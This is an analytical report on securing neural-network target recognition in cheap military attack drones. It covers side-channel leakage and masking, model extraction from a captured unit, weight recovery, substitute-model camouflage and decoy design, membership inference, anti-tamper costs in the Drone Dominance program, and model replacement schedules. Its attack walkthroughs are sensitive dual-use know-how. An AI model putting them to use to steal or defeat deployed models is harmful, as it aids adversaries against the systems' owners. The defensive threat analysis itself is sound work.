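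Dubey and colleagues point out that a network uses the same weights every time it runs, whereas designers can limit how often an encryption device uses a key before replacing it. This gives an attacker an advantage he lacks against many encryption devices. A captured drone left running at 30 frames a second processes about 2.6 million frames in a day, and the captor can choose every frame. Dubey and colleagues say attacks on unprotected networks have needed only a few thousand runs.

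The input images can leak as well as the network. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, presents an attack that recovers inputs from the Edge TPU's emissions. This is a serious problem for a device that processes medical images, but less so for a captured drone, because the captor supplies the images.

### Masking and its cost

Masking splits each secret value into random shares. Take a weight of 23, which is 00010111 in binary, and a fresh random number r:

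r = 10110010

23 ⊕ r = 10100101

The chip processes the two shares separately throughout the calculation. Each share looks like random noise, so measuring either one reveals nothing about the weight. Each run uses a different r, so averaging measurements over many runs doesn't reveal the weight either.

The arithmetic becomes more complicated. Multiplying two bits x and y normally takes one logic gate. If x is split into x₁ and x₂, and y into y₁ and y₂, the chip has to calculate

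x·y = x₁y₁ ⊕ x₁y₂ ⊕ x₂y₁ ⊕ x₂y₂

That takes four multiplications instead of one. The chip also has to mix in a new random bit, or the partial results could reveal x or y. Adding two numbers involves many such steps, since each carry depends on multiplying bits.

Dubey and colleagues built the first fully masked neural-network hardware in 2020 and improved it the following year. The later version used 4.7 times as many basic logic elements and 6.6 times as many registers as the unprotected design, but took only 3% longer to run because the extra circuits worked in parallel. The team recorded the 2020 version's power use 2 million times over a week and found no sign of the weights, though they did find traces of the input picture.

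Their network recognized handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel images. It had about 2.8 million one-bit weights, which all fit on the chip, so the experiment didn't involve the memory bus. An accelerator for the drone has many more multipliers, and making its logic nearly five times larger would be very expensive. The masking also protects only against an attacker who analyzes one point in the calculation at a time. Someone who combines measurements of both shares can in principle recover the secret, so the team also randomized the order of the calculations to make the measurements harder to match up.

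A program that buys a commercial board can't add masked circuits to it. Kurian and colleagues therefore looked for a defense that works on a finished Edge TPU. They train several versions of each protected layer, with different weights but nearly the same behavior. The device picks one version at random for each run, so an attacker who averages many runs gets a mixture of the versions.

The Edge TPU can't follow an instruction to choose between versions, so for some layers it has to calculate every version and multiply the unwanted results by zero. This causes much of the slowdown.

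| Network | Versions of each protected layer | Time per picture | Model size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 2.2 ms, up to 7.5 ms | 0.49 MB, up to 1.11 MB | 96.6 percent, up to 97.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 8 | 2.2 ms, up to 11.3 ms | 0.49 MB, up to 2.10 MB | 96.6 percent, down to 96.1 |
| Small photographs | 2 | 2.2 ms, up to 5.7 ms | 1.13 MB, up to 2.33 MB | 72.4 percent, down to 71.9 |
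| EfficientNet, first two layers only | 3 | 19.5 ms, up to 62.0 ms | 5.46 MB, up to 5.69 MB | 87.4 percent, down to 87.1 |

In the tests, the protected networks took 2.58 to 5.57 times as long to run, and their model files were 1.04 to 4.33 times as large. EfficientNet slowed from about 51 pictures a second to 16, even though the team protected only two of its layers. A drone that needs 30 pictures a second would have to use a smaller network or a faster chip.

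Kurian and colleagues measured the leakage by comparing the chip's emissions when it processed one fixed picture with those when it processed random pictures. A score above 4.5 means the two sets of recordings can be told apart. With two versions per layer, the score for the digit network's second layer fell from 312 to 101. Because the score grows with the square root of the number of recordings, an attacker would need roughly ten times as many to get the same signal as before. This slows the attack, but someone who has months to work on a captured weapon can collect that many.

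Most of the second layer's scores fell below 4.5 with eight versions trained to differ as much as possible. This test used 20,000 recordings, a fifth as many as the earlier one, and the scores would probably have been about twice as high with as many recordings as before. The first layer's highest score was still 42, which Kurian and colleagues attribute to leakage of the input picture, something their method isn't meant to hide.

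It is hard to say which of these defenses the drone's designers should choose, because the published overheads were measured on different systems: a simulator, a digit recognizer on a programmable chip, and a commercial accelerator. Tsiatsikas and colleagues' May 2026 review covers 71 works on AI that runs on the device itself, and they report that no comprehensive framework exists for comparing the defenses. About half the defenses they reviewed address theft of the model or similar intellectual property, compared with a quarter of the attack papers. About a third of the attack papers concern inputs that fool the network, but they found no defense papers on that problem.

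### The GUARD project

The Pentagon has funded at least one attempt to protect a graphics processor for use in the field. The Validated GPU Based Secure Processing Module, or GUARD, is a $4.8 million project led by Northrop Grumman, according to DoD's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects*. The project aims to prototype a small, low-power module that can run new AI software near the front. Its stated goals include preventing the "exfiltration of critical program information".

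The team plans to combine a commercial NVIDIA graphics processor with a separate "root of security" rather than design a new processor. The root of security will protect stored data and check that the surroundings are safe before letting the graphics processor handle anything critical. NVIDIA's products already offer secure boot, memory encryption and trusted execution environments. The University of Maryland is looking for vulnerabilities, Battelle is modeling the security, and a company called NHanced is due to integrate the hardware later.

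Using a commercial chip should give the military up-to-date performance at a reasonable price, but the team can't rebuild the chip's arithmetic units with masked logic. In its description of the module, DoD promises techniques against side-channel attacks during startup but doesn't mention leakage during inference. The module's ability to check its surroundings might partly make up for this if it won't run the model on a laboratory bench.

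A related $7.8 million project at Idaho Scientific instead builds security into a new processor chip. The chip's memory protection is meant to stop attackers from reading or altering memory and from recovering data that survives a loss of power. The project's first year covers only early design work and a demonstration on a programmable chip.

GUARD is also at an early stage. DoD expected the project to raise the technology from level 2 or 3 on its readiness scale, where engineers work out and test the basic concept, to level 5, where they test the main parts together in realistic conditions. Equipment proven in actual operations is at level 9. DoD's undated description gives no test results, and there appears to be no later public report on the project as of early October 2026.

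## What a working captured unit reveals without its weights

Even if the designers prevent anyone from reading the weights from storage, from memory or from the chip's emissions, the drone still has to recognize trucks. A captor who gets it running can show it pictures and record what it reports. Encryption can't prevent this, because the drone decrypts its own model to classify them.

Once the captor has enough images and the unit's answers to them, he can train his own network to give the same answers, a technique called model extraction. The copy has different weights but behaves in much the same way, which may be all he needs to learn how to hide his trucks from the weapon.

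### What the captor needs

The drone has to start and unlock its model, the captor has to get pictures into it, and he has to observe its answers.

Whether a captured drone starts depends mostly on where its key is kept. If the ground crew loaded the key before takeoff and the crash cut the power, the attack fails because there is no working model to query. A foreign buyer doesn't have this problem, because the drone he bought comes in working order. Tamper sensors may not stop the attack, since nobody has to open the case to put a screen in front of the lens.

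Isakov and colleagues count a device's sensors among the ordinary routes for attacking its neural network. A captor could show the camera images on a screen, but a camera focused on distant ground would need an extra lens to see them sharply, and a thermal camera wouldn't see the picture on an ordinary screen. The captor could instead unplug the camera and send images down its cable. If the software looks for vehicles only during flight, the captor would also have to simulate height, movement and satellite signals. Weapons makers build test benches like this for their own products, so a foreign laboratory can presumably build one too.

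The network's outputs may be harder to get, because the drone sends its reports over an encrypted radio link. But if the radio transmits only when the network has found something, the captor can detect this without decrypting anything. A camera that turns to follow a truck also shows that the network has detected it. The drone could hide when it is reporting by transmitting all the time, but this would use more power and make the drone easier for the enemy to locate in flight.

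If every frame produces an answer, one day of testing gives the captor about 2.6 million pairs of pictures and answers.

### Training a copy

A very simple model can be copied with school algebra. Suppose it takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and reports a probability p, where

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The attacker asks about (0, 0), which gives him b. Asking about (1, 0) gives him w₁ + b, and (0, 1) gives w₂ + b, so three queries reveal the whole model. According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that attackers could closely copy linear models, decision trees and shallow neural networks with a moderate number of queries.

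Nobody can solve for 50 million weights this way, so the captor trains a substitute. He adjusts its weights to reduce

L = Σ d(g(xᵢ), f(xᵢ))

where f(xᵢ) is the drone's answer to picture i, g(xᵢ) is the copy's answer and d measures how far apart they are. This is ordinary training, except that the drone supplies the labels instead of a person. Researchers judge the copy by its fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with the original, including when the original is wrong.

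Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, copied image classifiers, which name what a picture shows. They gave each classifier 5,000 pictures from a public collection, recorded only the label it returned, and used these labels to retrain a large public model. The copy of one classifier with ten everyday categories gave the same label as the original on 94 percent of new pictures. The match was about 61 percent for a classifier with 67 types of indoor scene and 63 percent for one with 256 types of object.

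The 94 percent is less impressive than it looks. The original was right about 97.6 percent of those pictures and the copy about 94.5 percent. Two classifiers that good would both be right on

0.976 × 0.945 ≈ 0.92

of the pictures even if their mistakes had nothing to do with each other. Most of the agreement therefore says little about whether the copy picked up the original's particular mistakes, which are what someone designing camouflage wants to know.

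Copying worked less well when the original was a smaller, older type of network, and agreement on the ten categories fell to 73 percent. Raj and Varma's explanation is that an owner who starts from a powerful public model is using knowledge the thief can download too. A drone program that fine-tunes a public model to save money may therefore make its network easier to copy.

The drone's network is an object detector, so it must both locate and name each vehicle in a picture. Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) reported in *MEAOD* an "extraction performance of over 70%" against such networks with 10,000 queries. Their attacker received every box, label and confidence score, which is far more than a burst of radio traffic reveals, and had many pictures similar to the original network's training data. The network's handling of rare object types was hard to copy because few of the attacker's pictures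 contained them, but an army that wants to know how the drone classifies its missile launchers can photograph more of them.

### Recovering the exact weights

Other researchers try to recover the weights themselves from a network's answers. Many networks use neurons that output zero until their input passes a certain point, after which the output rises in a straight line. A network with one such neuron might calculate

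f(x) = 3 × max(0, 2x − 1)

Its graph is flat up to x = 0.5 and then slopes upward. The attacker looks for the bend by calculating

f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2f(x)

This is zero on any straight stretch. At x = 0.5, with δ = 0.1, it is 0.6. He learns from the position of the bend that the 2 inside the brackets is twice the 1, and from the change in slope that 3 × 2 = 6. He can't find the 3 and the 2 separately, but any network with the same bend and the same slope gives the same answers. In a larger network he has to repeat this for thousands of inputs and work through the layers in order.

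Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) recovered small image networks this way in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*. They also worked out the architecture, which earlier attacks on image networks had assumed the attacker knew. One recovery took about 1.5 million queries and required the network's raw output numbers.

Extraction is much harder for attackers who see only the final label. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), Ito, Miura and Todo recovered networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Such a network has about 14,000 weights, while the drone's model has 50 million. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reported extracting nearly a million weights, but Ito and colleagues note that one step of that experiment used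 information from inside the network.

| Work | What it copied | Queries | Time at 30 a second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and Varma | Classifiers built on a large public model | 5,000 | Under 3 minutes | 61 to 94 percent agreement |
| Li and colleagues | Object detectors | 10,000 | Under 6 minutes | "Over 70%" |
| Liu and colleagues | A small image network, from raw outputs | 1.5 million | 14 hours | Architecture and weights |
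| Ito and colleagues | Four hidden layers, from labels | 5.3 billion | 5.6 years | 98 to 100 percent agreement |
| Ito and colleagues | Six hidden layers, from labels | 106 billion | 112 years | Over 99 percent agreement |

Exact recovery is therefore a remote danger for the drone. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that a single neuron that is almost always active can block a label-only attack, and that catching it inactive becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), these attacks also rely on very precise arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and don't work on larger image networks that use 16-bit arithmetic. The drone's weights have only 8 bits, so what should be a clean bend becomes a series of small steps.

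Rounding is less useful against imitation. *How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?* (2026) found that well-structured questions could still capture much of the behavior of language models compressed for small devices.

### How far a sealed drone resembles the laboratory

Most of this research models the attacker as a customer of an online service, who pays for each query and can lose his account. Neither limit applies to someone who has captured a working unit.

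The captor learns less from each query, however. Raj and Varma fed their pictures into the network as clean digital files, whereas a captor working through the lens has to deal with blur, noise and reflections, and may get only one yes or no per frame. The drone's task is also more specialized than telling cats from trucks, so the 61 percent for indoor scenes may be a better guide than the 94 percent. But *D-ADD* (2025) notes that copying works best when the query pictures resemble the training data, and the captor can photograph the vehicles the drone is trained to recognize, because his own army has them.

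He would probably need many more pictures than Raj and Varma to get the same agreement, but he can show the drone a hundred times as many in under five hours.

### Why a poor copy can still be useful

A copy that disagrees with the drone on a third of pictures would be a poor replacement for it, but it can still help the captor design camouflage. He has the copy's weights, so he can calculate which changes to a truck's paint lower the copy's score fastest. He then tries the resulting pattern on the drone. In 2017, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute on an image classifier's answers and used it to design pictures that fooled the original.

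This can work because networks that learn the same task often rely on similar features, such as the shape of a truck's shadow, but it also often fails. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) tested such attacks on programs that detect hateful text. Attacks designed on a stolen copy typically fooled the original 21 to 52 percent of the time, less often than attacks aimed directly at the original. The rates for pictures of trucks could be quite different.

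Even 21 percent would be plenty for a captor. If he designs ten patterns and each has an independent 21 percent chance of fooling the drone, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.91

Patterns designed from the same copy will tend to fail together, so the real chance of success is lower, but the captor can design hundreds. He can also test them on the captured drone to find out which ones work before he paints any trucks.

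Training several copies might also help. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, found that copies with similar fidelity can differ considerably in other ways. A pattern that fools a single copy may just exploit a quirk of that copy, so one that fools five different copies is more likely to fool the original.

A pattern painted on a truck is less effective than a change to a digital picture. Suppose each camera pixel covers 10 centimeters of ground and the preprocessing code halves the resolution. Details much smaller than 20 centimeters then blur together, so the pattern has to work in large patches. It also has to work despite mud, shade and changes in viewing angle, and the paint may not match the colors on the screen. But the captor can test for all of these problems by parking a painted truck in front of the captured drone's camera.

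The captor may prefer to make the drone detect objects that aren't there. *Steal Now and Attack Later* (2024) describes an attack that makes object detectors report ghost objects to overload the system, and reports that it also works on Google's public vision services. An army could use the same idea to design cheap decoys that the drone reports as missile launchers, to waste American analysts' time.

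### What the answers reveal about the training data

The captor can learn which vehicles the drone recognizes by showing it pictures of them. Suppose it reliably recognizes a new launcher that looks like no other vehicle and has been kept at a single base by his army. Then the Americans have probably obtained pictures from that base, and he can start looking for the source.

Membership inference tests whether a particular picture was in a model's training set. It works because networks tend to give more confident answers about pictures they were trained on. Isakov and colleagues cite research in which it succeeded even though the attacker saw only the model's answers and knew nothing about its training data.

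The result is only as useful as the captor's choice of pictures. Suppose the drone's network gives a score above 0.98 to 60 percent of its training pictures and to 20 percent of similar pictures that it has never processed before. If half the captor's pictures come from the training set, a score above 0.98 correctly identifies a training picture

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75 percent

of the time. If only one picture in a thousand comes from the training set, the figure drops to about 0.3 percent. Testing random photographs is therefore nearly pointless. But a counterintelligence officer who suspects that someone is passing photographs to the Americans could test the ones that each suspect had access to. He would need the scores, which the encrypted radio link hides.

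An attacker may also try to reconstruct the training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes model inversion, which uses a model's confidence and the boundaries between its categories to infer its training data. A training set of 100,000 1-megabyte pictures is 2,000 times as large as the drone's weights, so the weights can't contain most of the detail an attacker would want to recover. A few unusual pictures might survive in some form, but a detector outputs boxes and scores, so it can't simply display them.

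A language model is riskier because it can repeat text from its training data. Isakov and colleagues mention predictive keyboards that memorized PIN codes and passwords. If a larger drone carries a language model trained on classified reports, a captor who asks the right question might get it to repeat a sentence from one of them. The surest protection is to leave the most sensitive reports out of the training data, whether or not that data is CPI.

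### Refusing to work for a captor

Designers could make the drone run its network only on an authorized mission. The crew would load a digitally signed file that specifies an area and a time, and the drone would not look for vehicles outside that area or time. If only software enforces this rule, the captor can imitate satellite signals for the right place and time, or look for a flaw that lets him skip the check. Withholding part of the key is safer, because the drone then can't decrypt the model without permission from its operator.

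It is hard to decide how long the permission should last. A drone that needs a new one every ten minutes stops recognizing vehicles soon after the enemy jams its radio. A two-hour permission would cover most interruptions, but at 30 frames a second it would also allow 216,000 queries, far more than Raj and Varma used. Two hours could still work, because the captor probably needs days to set up a test bench. The drone would have to erase the key when the time ran out, and it would need a clock that nobody can stop or set back.

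Authenticated sensors make it harder to feed in false pictures. The camera adds a cryptographic check value to every frame, and the computer ignores frames without a valid one. This stops the captor from sending images down the cable, but not from putting a screen in front of the lens. The drone could also compare its sensors and refuse to run the network if, for instance, the ground is moving in the picture while the motion sensor registers nothing. The captor can get around that check by putting the drone on a moving platform. A faulty motion sensor could also disable recognition on a real mission, and technicians who replace a broken camera would need keys to pair the new one with the computer.

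Of these measures, withholding the key seems the most useful, because the captor then has no working model to question.

### Giving him less to learn from

The drone could omit its confidence scores and report only "truck" instead of "truck, 0.83". With scores, the captor needs two pictures to see whether a painted stripe helps hide the truck. Without them, he has to fade each picture until the drone stops reporting the truck, then compare how much fading each one took. If he halves the range at every step, ten steps find that point to within about one part in a thousand, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. That takes a third of a second at 30 frames a second. But without scores, the American operator can't tell a near-certain truck from a doubtful one. It would be better to send him the scores over the encrypted link and keep them off every other output.

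Random variation in the answers doesn't reliably stop copying. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) tested networks that convert their input into random pulses, so the same picture can get different answers. This made copies of a handwritten-digit recognizer less faithful but made little difference for pictures of clothing. On a set of small color photographs, the copies were slightly more faithful than those of an ordinary network. The drone's operator would also have to tolerate answers that change from frame to frame.

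A query limit has to allow enough queries for a normal mission. A three-hour flight uses 324,000 frames, about 65 times as many as Raj and Varma's attack used. The limit would therefore stop only attempts to recover the exact weights, which are already impractical against a network as large as the drone's. Extra queries also don't always help the attacker. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) found that some copies of language models got worse when the attacker went from 1,000 queries to 10,000. And if a long battle used up the drone's allowance, its crew would lose the recognition network during the fighting.

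A watermark can help show that a network was copied, but it doesn't prevent copying. The developers train the network to give planned wrong answers to a few secret pictures. If a foreign drone later gives the same wrong answers, its network probably came from the American one. This could help the United States show that a buyer passed the model to a third country, if the mark survives copying and the Americans can obtain the foreign drone. The planned mistakes are also a weakness, because an enemy who discovers the secret pattern could paint it on a truck to try to make the drone misidentify it.

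### Older weapons on the test bench

Engineers could test how captured weapons respond to inputs long before any of them carried a neural network. They could mount a heat-seeking missile's seeker on a bench, power it, and move a hot lamp and a flare in front of it to learn which one it follows. In Huber and Scott's invented story, the enemy wants the missile's software to update his jammers. He could also play jamming signals at the working seeker and keep the ones that disrupt its tracking.

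Such testing is cheaper on a neural network. Testing a radar seeker requires expensive signal generators, whereas testing a network that uses an ordinary camera takes little more than a screen and a computer. But a network is harder to understand than a simple seeker, which follows rules its designers chose, so an engineer who finds one weakness in the seeker can often explain it and predict others. A network's mistakes may have no usable explanation, though an automated search can still find them.

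The weaknesses also last for different lengths of time. A heat seeker that can't tell an engine from a flare because it detects only one band of infrared will have that weakness until it gets a new sensor. The US military can replace a compromised network without changing the drone's hardware, although the new network may share some of the old one's mistakes if it was trained on the same images.

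## Cost, upkeep and model updates on expendable systems

When a drone is too cheap to protect well, replacing a compromised AI model is an attractive alternative to protecting it. Anti-tamper protection developed around expensive aircraft and missiles, which the military buys in modest numbers. The Pentagon is now buying small attack drones by the tens of thousands, and it will lose nearly every one it uses, because they fly into their targets and explode.

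Suppose a protection module, with a secure chip, a tamper-detecting cover and a backup battery, adds $2,000 to the price of a weapon. That is 0.1 percent of a $2 million missile, but 40 percent of a $5,000 drone.

### Prices and quantities

The main purchase is the Drone Dominance Program, a $1.1 billion effort in four rounds, each starting with a flying competition called a Gauntlet. The first round led to an order for 30,000 drones, according to the War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026). The department wants to field more than 200,000 armed, AI-enabled drones by 2027, and expects the unit cost to fall from $5,000 to about $3,000. Its original target was $2,300 per drone, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (2025).

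The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second round, according to Harper (2026), *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), issued through a Pentagon contracting channel, lists the official prices as $4,500 for a long-range drone and $3,500 for a close-quarters drone, plus $3,250 for each munition.

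The department is also holding a contest for reusable bomber drones. It expects to spend about $32 million on up to 1,200 of them, or roughly $26,700 each with their logistics packages (DefenseScoop, 2026). DSIAC, a Defense Department information center, asked industry about $800 drones for hunting other drones. In its inquiry, it listed "Encryption: none" among the criteria but didn't explain whether that refers to the radio link or to stored software.

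| Weapon | Price | A $2,000 module as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| Drone in DSIAC's inquiry | $800 | 250 percent |
| Close-quarters attack drone | $3,500 | 57 percent |
| Long-range attack drone | $4,500 | 44 percent |
| First-round attack drone | $5,000 | 40 percent |
| Reusable bomber drone | About $26,700 | 7.5 percent |
| Hypothetical missile | $2,000,000 | 0.1 percent |

If the department buys 30,000 of each type as projected, the second round's 60,000 drones would cost $240 million without munitions. Modules for all of them would cost another $120 million. With only the original $240 million, the department could buy 40,000 protected drones instead of 60,000 unprotected ones.

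The share of the price is still a slightly misleading measure, because drones that carry the same weights share one secret. Protecting a whole fleet makes financial sense only if

N × c < r × V

where N is the number of weapons, c is the cost of protecting each one, V is the cost of losing the secret, and r is how much the protection reduces the probability of losing it. With 60,000 drones, a $2,000 module and r = 0.9, the secret has to be worth at least $133 million. With 1,000 missiles, $2.2 million is enough.

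If losing the drones' network would cost $5 million and protection would cut the risk by half, the program could justify spending about $42 per drone. It can't save money by protecting only every tenth drone, since the enemy would examine an unprotected one.

### What the solicitation asks for

The 18-page main text of the second-round solicitation never mentions anti-tamper, CPI or protecting the software on a drone. It does require companies to assess the security of their own computers and comply with export controls. It also lists automatic target recognition as a feature of particular interest, so some of these drones will probably carry trained models.

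The drones may still have protection. The anti-tamper directive applies to any CPI on them whether or not a solicitation mentions it, and the details would be restricted anyway. However, officials may have decided that the drones contain no CPI, which is likely if they are mostly unmodified commercial products. Some companies probably encrypt their models to stop competitors from copying them.

However, the incentives discourage anything more expensive. According to S2MARTS, the government will judge mission performance, feedback from military operators, supply chains and production capacity. A company that adds a $2,000 module has to pay for it out of a fixed price and has no obvious way to earn points for it. Companies may show features that don't fit within the set prices only in an optional demonstration.

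NSTXL's *Drone Dominance* page, where companies submit bids, gives October 13, 2026 as the deadline for the third round. The accompanying documents include a software safety program for armed drones. The program is presumably meant to prevent accidents with warheads, but because it already examines the software, it would be a convenient place to check security too.

### Weight, schedule and repairs

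The power a small drone needs to hover rises roughly with its mass to the power of 1.5. If a 2.5-kilogram drone gains a 200-gram module, it needs

(2.7 / 2.5)^1.5 ≈ 1.12

times as much power, and a battery that lasted 20 minutes now lasts less than 18. The module would also weigh 40 percent as much as the smallest warhead the department accepts on a close-quarters drone. The electricity it uses matters much less. If the drone needs 300 watts to stay in the air, a module that draws 2 watts shortens the flight by about 8 seconds.

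Companies also have little time to add protection. Those in the second Gauntlet had roughly five weeks to deliver 120 armed drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*. The winners must deliver half their order within two and a half months and the rest within five. After that the government pays 20 percent less, and after eight months it may cancel any drones not yet delivered. Anti-tamper contributed to a six-month delay in one program GAO reviewed. The same delay here would push both halves of a company's order past eight months, so the government could cancel all of it.

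Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, reported that parts shortages had already slowed drone deliveries from the first round. A secure chip that only one company makes would add another part that could delay deliveries.

Sealing the computer need not stop soldiers from replacing a propeller or a battery. They could also move the sealed computer to another airframe, but they could not repair it or use its memory card in a second computer if the key works only in the first. At these prices, they would probably discard a broken computer. They would then have to destroy it or send it home, because an enemy who found it could learn as much from it as from a crashed drone.

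S2MARTS also tells companies that the government values open architecture, which means published interfaces that let one company's equipment work with another's. Published interfaces don't reveal a model's weights, but they make it somewhat easier for a captor to build a test bench. They also complicate the use of authenticated cameras, which would stop him from feeding in pictures by cable. The drones' night-vision equipment must be swappable in the field, so with authentication, a soldier who attaches a night camera would have to pair its key with the computer before using it.

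Commercial computers can still provide some protection, because many already include secure boot and storage encryption. Using these features takes one-time engineering work rather than extra hardware on every drone. If that work costs $1 million, it comes to about $17 for each of 60,000 drones, which is within the $42 limit. A good laboratory may defeat these features, but they stop someone who can only copy a memory card.

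### Attempts at cheaper protection

The Air Force has funded at least one project aimed at expendable weapons. Secmation (2022), a small company in North Carolina, announced a $1.8 million award for its Secure AI Processing Platform for Expendable Systems (SAPPES). The Air Force's Armament Directorate had received more than 70 proposals and invited 18 companies to pitch to a panel of senior officials.

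SAPPES puts Secmation's security software on the Versal AI Edge, a commercial chip with a built-in AI accelerator. The software includes Anneal, a hypervisor that divides one computer into isolated compartments. A recognition network can run in one compartment while the code that handles secrets runs in another, so a malicious instruction hidden in the AI software shouldn't reach those secrets. A separate component encrypts information classified up to Secret. The plan called for a final demonstration in an Air Force laboratory on a munition seeker's processor.

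Secmation's announcement gives no unit price, which would matter most to a drone program. BAE Systems, a large defense contractor, said it would help bring the technology to its next-generation seekers, and weapons with such seekers probably cost much more than a $3,500 drone. Work on Anneal continues under a Missile Defense Agency contract to make it easier to use and to connect with other systems. The contract is worth up to $1,999,225 and runs until August 2027 (HigherGov, 2025).

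The DoD list that includes the GUARD graphics module also has two smaller projects. The Army Research Laboratory has $600,000 to improve a printable ink that physically destroys electronics. Printing it on a circuit board could be cheap, but the researchers are still working on getting consistent effects and on its shelf life, which matters because a drone may sit in a crate for years. The University of Notre Dame leads a $2.8 million project on an encryption circuit that does its calculations inside the memory. DoD hopes the circuit will use a sixtieth of the energy for a common type of encryption, which could make it easier for a system with a small battery to keep model weights encrypted in working memory.

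DARPA's *Automated Process for Codesign of Radiation Hardening and Security*, a small-business topic that closed in June 2026, encouraged proposals for chips that disguise their function and contain tamper sensors. Radiation resistance matters more for satellites than for cheap drones, but automated design could reduce design costs for both. A program pays for design once, so a security chip that costs $20 million to design adds about $333 to each of 60,000 drones, or $100 to each of 200,000, before manufacturing.

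### Carrying only what the mission needs

The main alternative is to assume that the enemy will capture the model, and so to put as little as possible on each drone and replace the model often.

The solicitation also lists "pixel locking", which doesn't require the drone to recognize vehicles. The operator marks a target on the video, and the drone follows that patch of the picture. A captor who takes such a drone apart learns how the tracking works, but not which vehicles the Americans can recognize. However, if the enemy jams the video link before the operator has marked the target, the drone has nothing to follow.

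A drone that must find targets by itself can carry a network that recognizes only the vehicles expected in its area. If intelligence officers expect two types of truck and one type of launcher in a valley, a network that recognizes just those three can be much smaller than one that recognizes fifty, and anyone who captures the drone learns nothing from it about the other 47. However, the drone will miss any other kind of vehicle the enemy moves into the valley, and the captor can infer something about what the Americans expected to find there.

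As with an export model, engineers should train the small network separately instead of cutting down the larger one. They should also avoid training it to imitate the network on an expensive missile, because it might then make the same mistakes and give the enemy an easier way to study the missile.

### When a captured model goes stale

A captured model is useless for countermeasures if the force replaces it before the enemy can exploit it. Say the force fields a new model every R days, and the enemy captures a working copy on the first day. He needs E days to extract or imitate it, find a paint scheme that fools it and repaint his trucks. His paint then works for this fraction of the model's service life:

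1 − E/R, or zero if E is greater than R

If an adversary needs 45 days to develop paint that defeats a model, and the force replaces its model every 30 days, the paint will always be too late. If the force replaces the model every 180 days, the paint will work for the last 135 of them, or 75 percent of the time.

The Gauntlets are planned about six months apart, but officials want companies to improve their drones faster than that. Owen West now directs the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office leading the program. In testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), he described winning companies working in weekly or monthly cycles. For the third round, the government plans a test environment in which companies can adapt their systems "in weeks rather than months". These are peacetime goals for drones in general, and they don't show how fast anyone can retrain and distribute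 a recognition model during a war. An adversary's E is even harder to estimate, and it will probably shrink with practice, because by the third captured model he will already have the test bench, the software and the paint.

The formula also assumes that the new model has different weaknesses. They may be the same if engineers start from the same public network and add a few hundred images to the same training set. A pattern that fooled the old model may then also fool the new one, so the enemy wouldn't have to start over.

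Engineers can check for this by designing camouflage against their own old model, as a captor would, and testing it on the new one. If the camouflage cuts the old model's detection rate from 95 percent to 40, for example, and the new model's to 50, the update has hardly helped. They could then train the new model on different images, use another architecture, or add images of the camouflaged trucks to the training set, though the enemy may still find a pattern they haven't thought of.

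Retraining can't fix some weaknesses. If a thermal camera can distinguish a launcher from an ordinary truck only by the hot exhaust at the back, every good model will rely on that exhaust. An enemy who learns this by studying one model can cover the exhaust, leaving later models with no way to tell the two vehicles apart. Replacing a captured model also can't undo what it has revealed about American intelligence, such as the identity of a source whose photographs gave him away.

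Having several suppliers limits the damage. The second round has five winners in each of two categories, and only Neros won a place in both. Under the solicitation's projected quantities, Neros would supply at most 14,000 of the 60,000 drones. If every company trains its own model, paint that fools one company's drones may not fool the rest. This advantage largely disappears if the companies all fine-tune the same public network or the government gives them a shared one.

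### Getting new models to the drones

To retrain a model, engineers need recent pictures of the enemy's vehicles, including any new paint. Unlike a reconnaissance drone, which returns with its pictures, a one-way drone destroys its recordings, so it has to send pictures over the video link to the ground control station, where they accumulate. The government may also depend on the manufacturer for retraining, because it gets only limited rights to the program's technical data.

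There is one set of ground equipment for every 20 drones, or 3,000 sets for 60,000 drones, so strong protection costs much less in the ground stations than in the drones. Putting a $2,000 module in each set would cost $6 million, or $100 per drone, compared with $120 million to put one in every drone. The station could hold the keys and load one into each drone just before takeoff, which helps if a crash cuts the drone's power. But a captured ground station would then be a more serious loss.

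Each new model should have a new key, so that a key from an old drone won't unlock it. If loading the model and its key takes two minutes per drone, 60,000 drones need 2,000 hours, but a crew with 20 drones finishes in 40 minutes. It is harder to get the update to every crew, including those with poor communications, and to every crate in a warehouse. After the EP-3 landing, the Americans took 11 days to replace one widely used GPS key, which is far smaller than a model.

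Someone also has to sign each model before the drones will accept it. If only an office in the United States can sign, units may wait most of the week for a weekly update. Letting every forward unit sign would avoid that delay, but an enemy who captured one laptop could then produce models that American drones would accept. As a reasonable compromise, the U.S. office could sign several models in advance and let units choose among them. It could also give a field team signing authority that expires after two weeks and covers only that team's drones.

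Each new version of the model needs testing against a fixed set of pictures, including things the drone must not attack, before anyone approves and signs it. A model retrained in a hurry might recognize the repainted trucks but start mistaking ambulances for them, which on an armed drone is worse than missing a truck.

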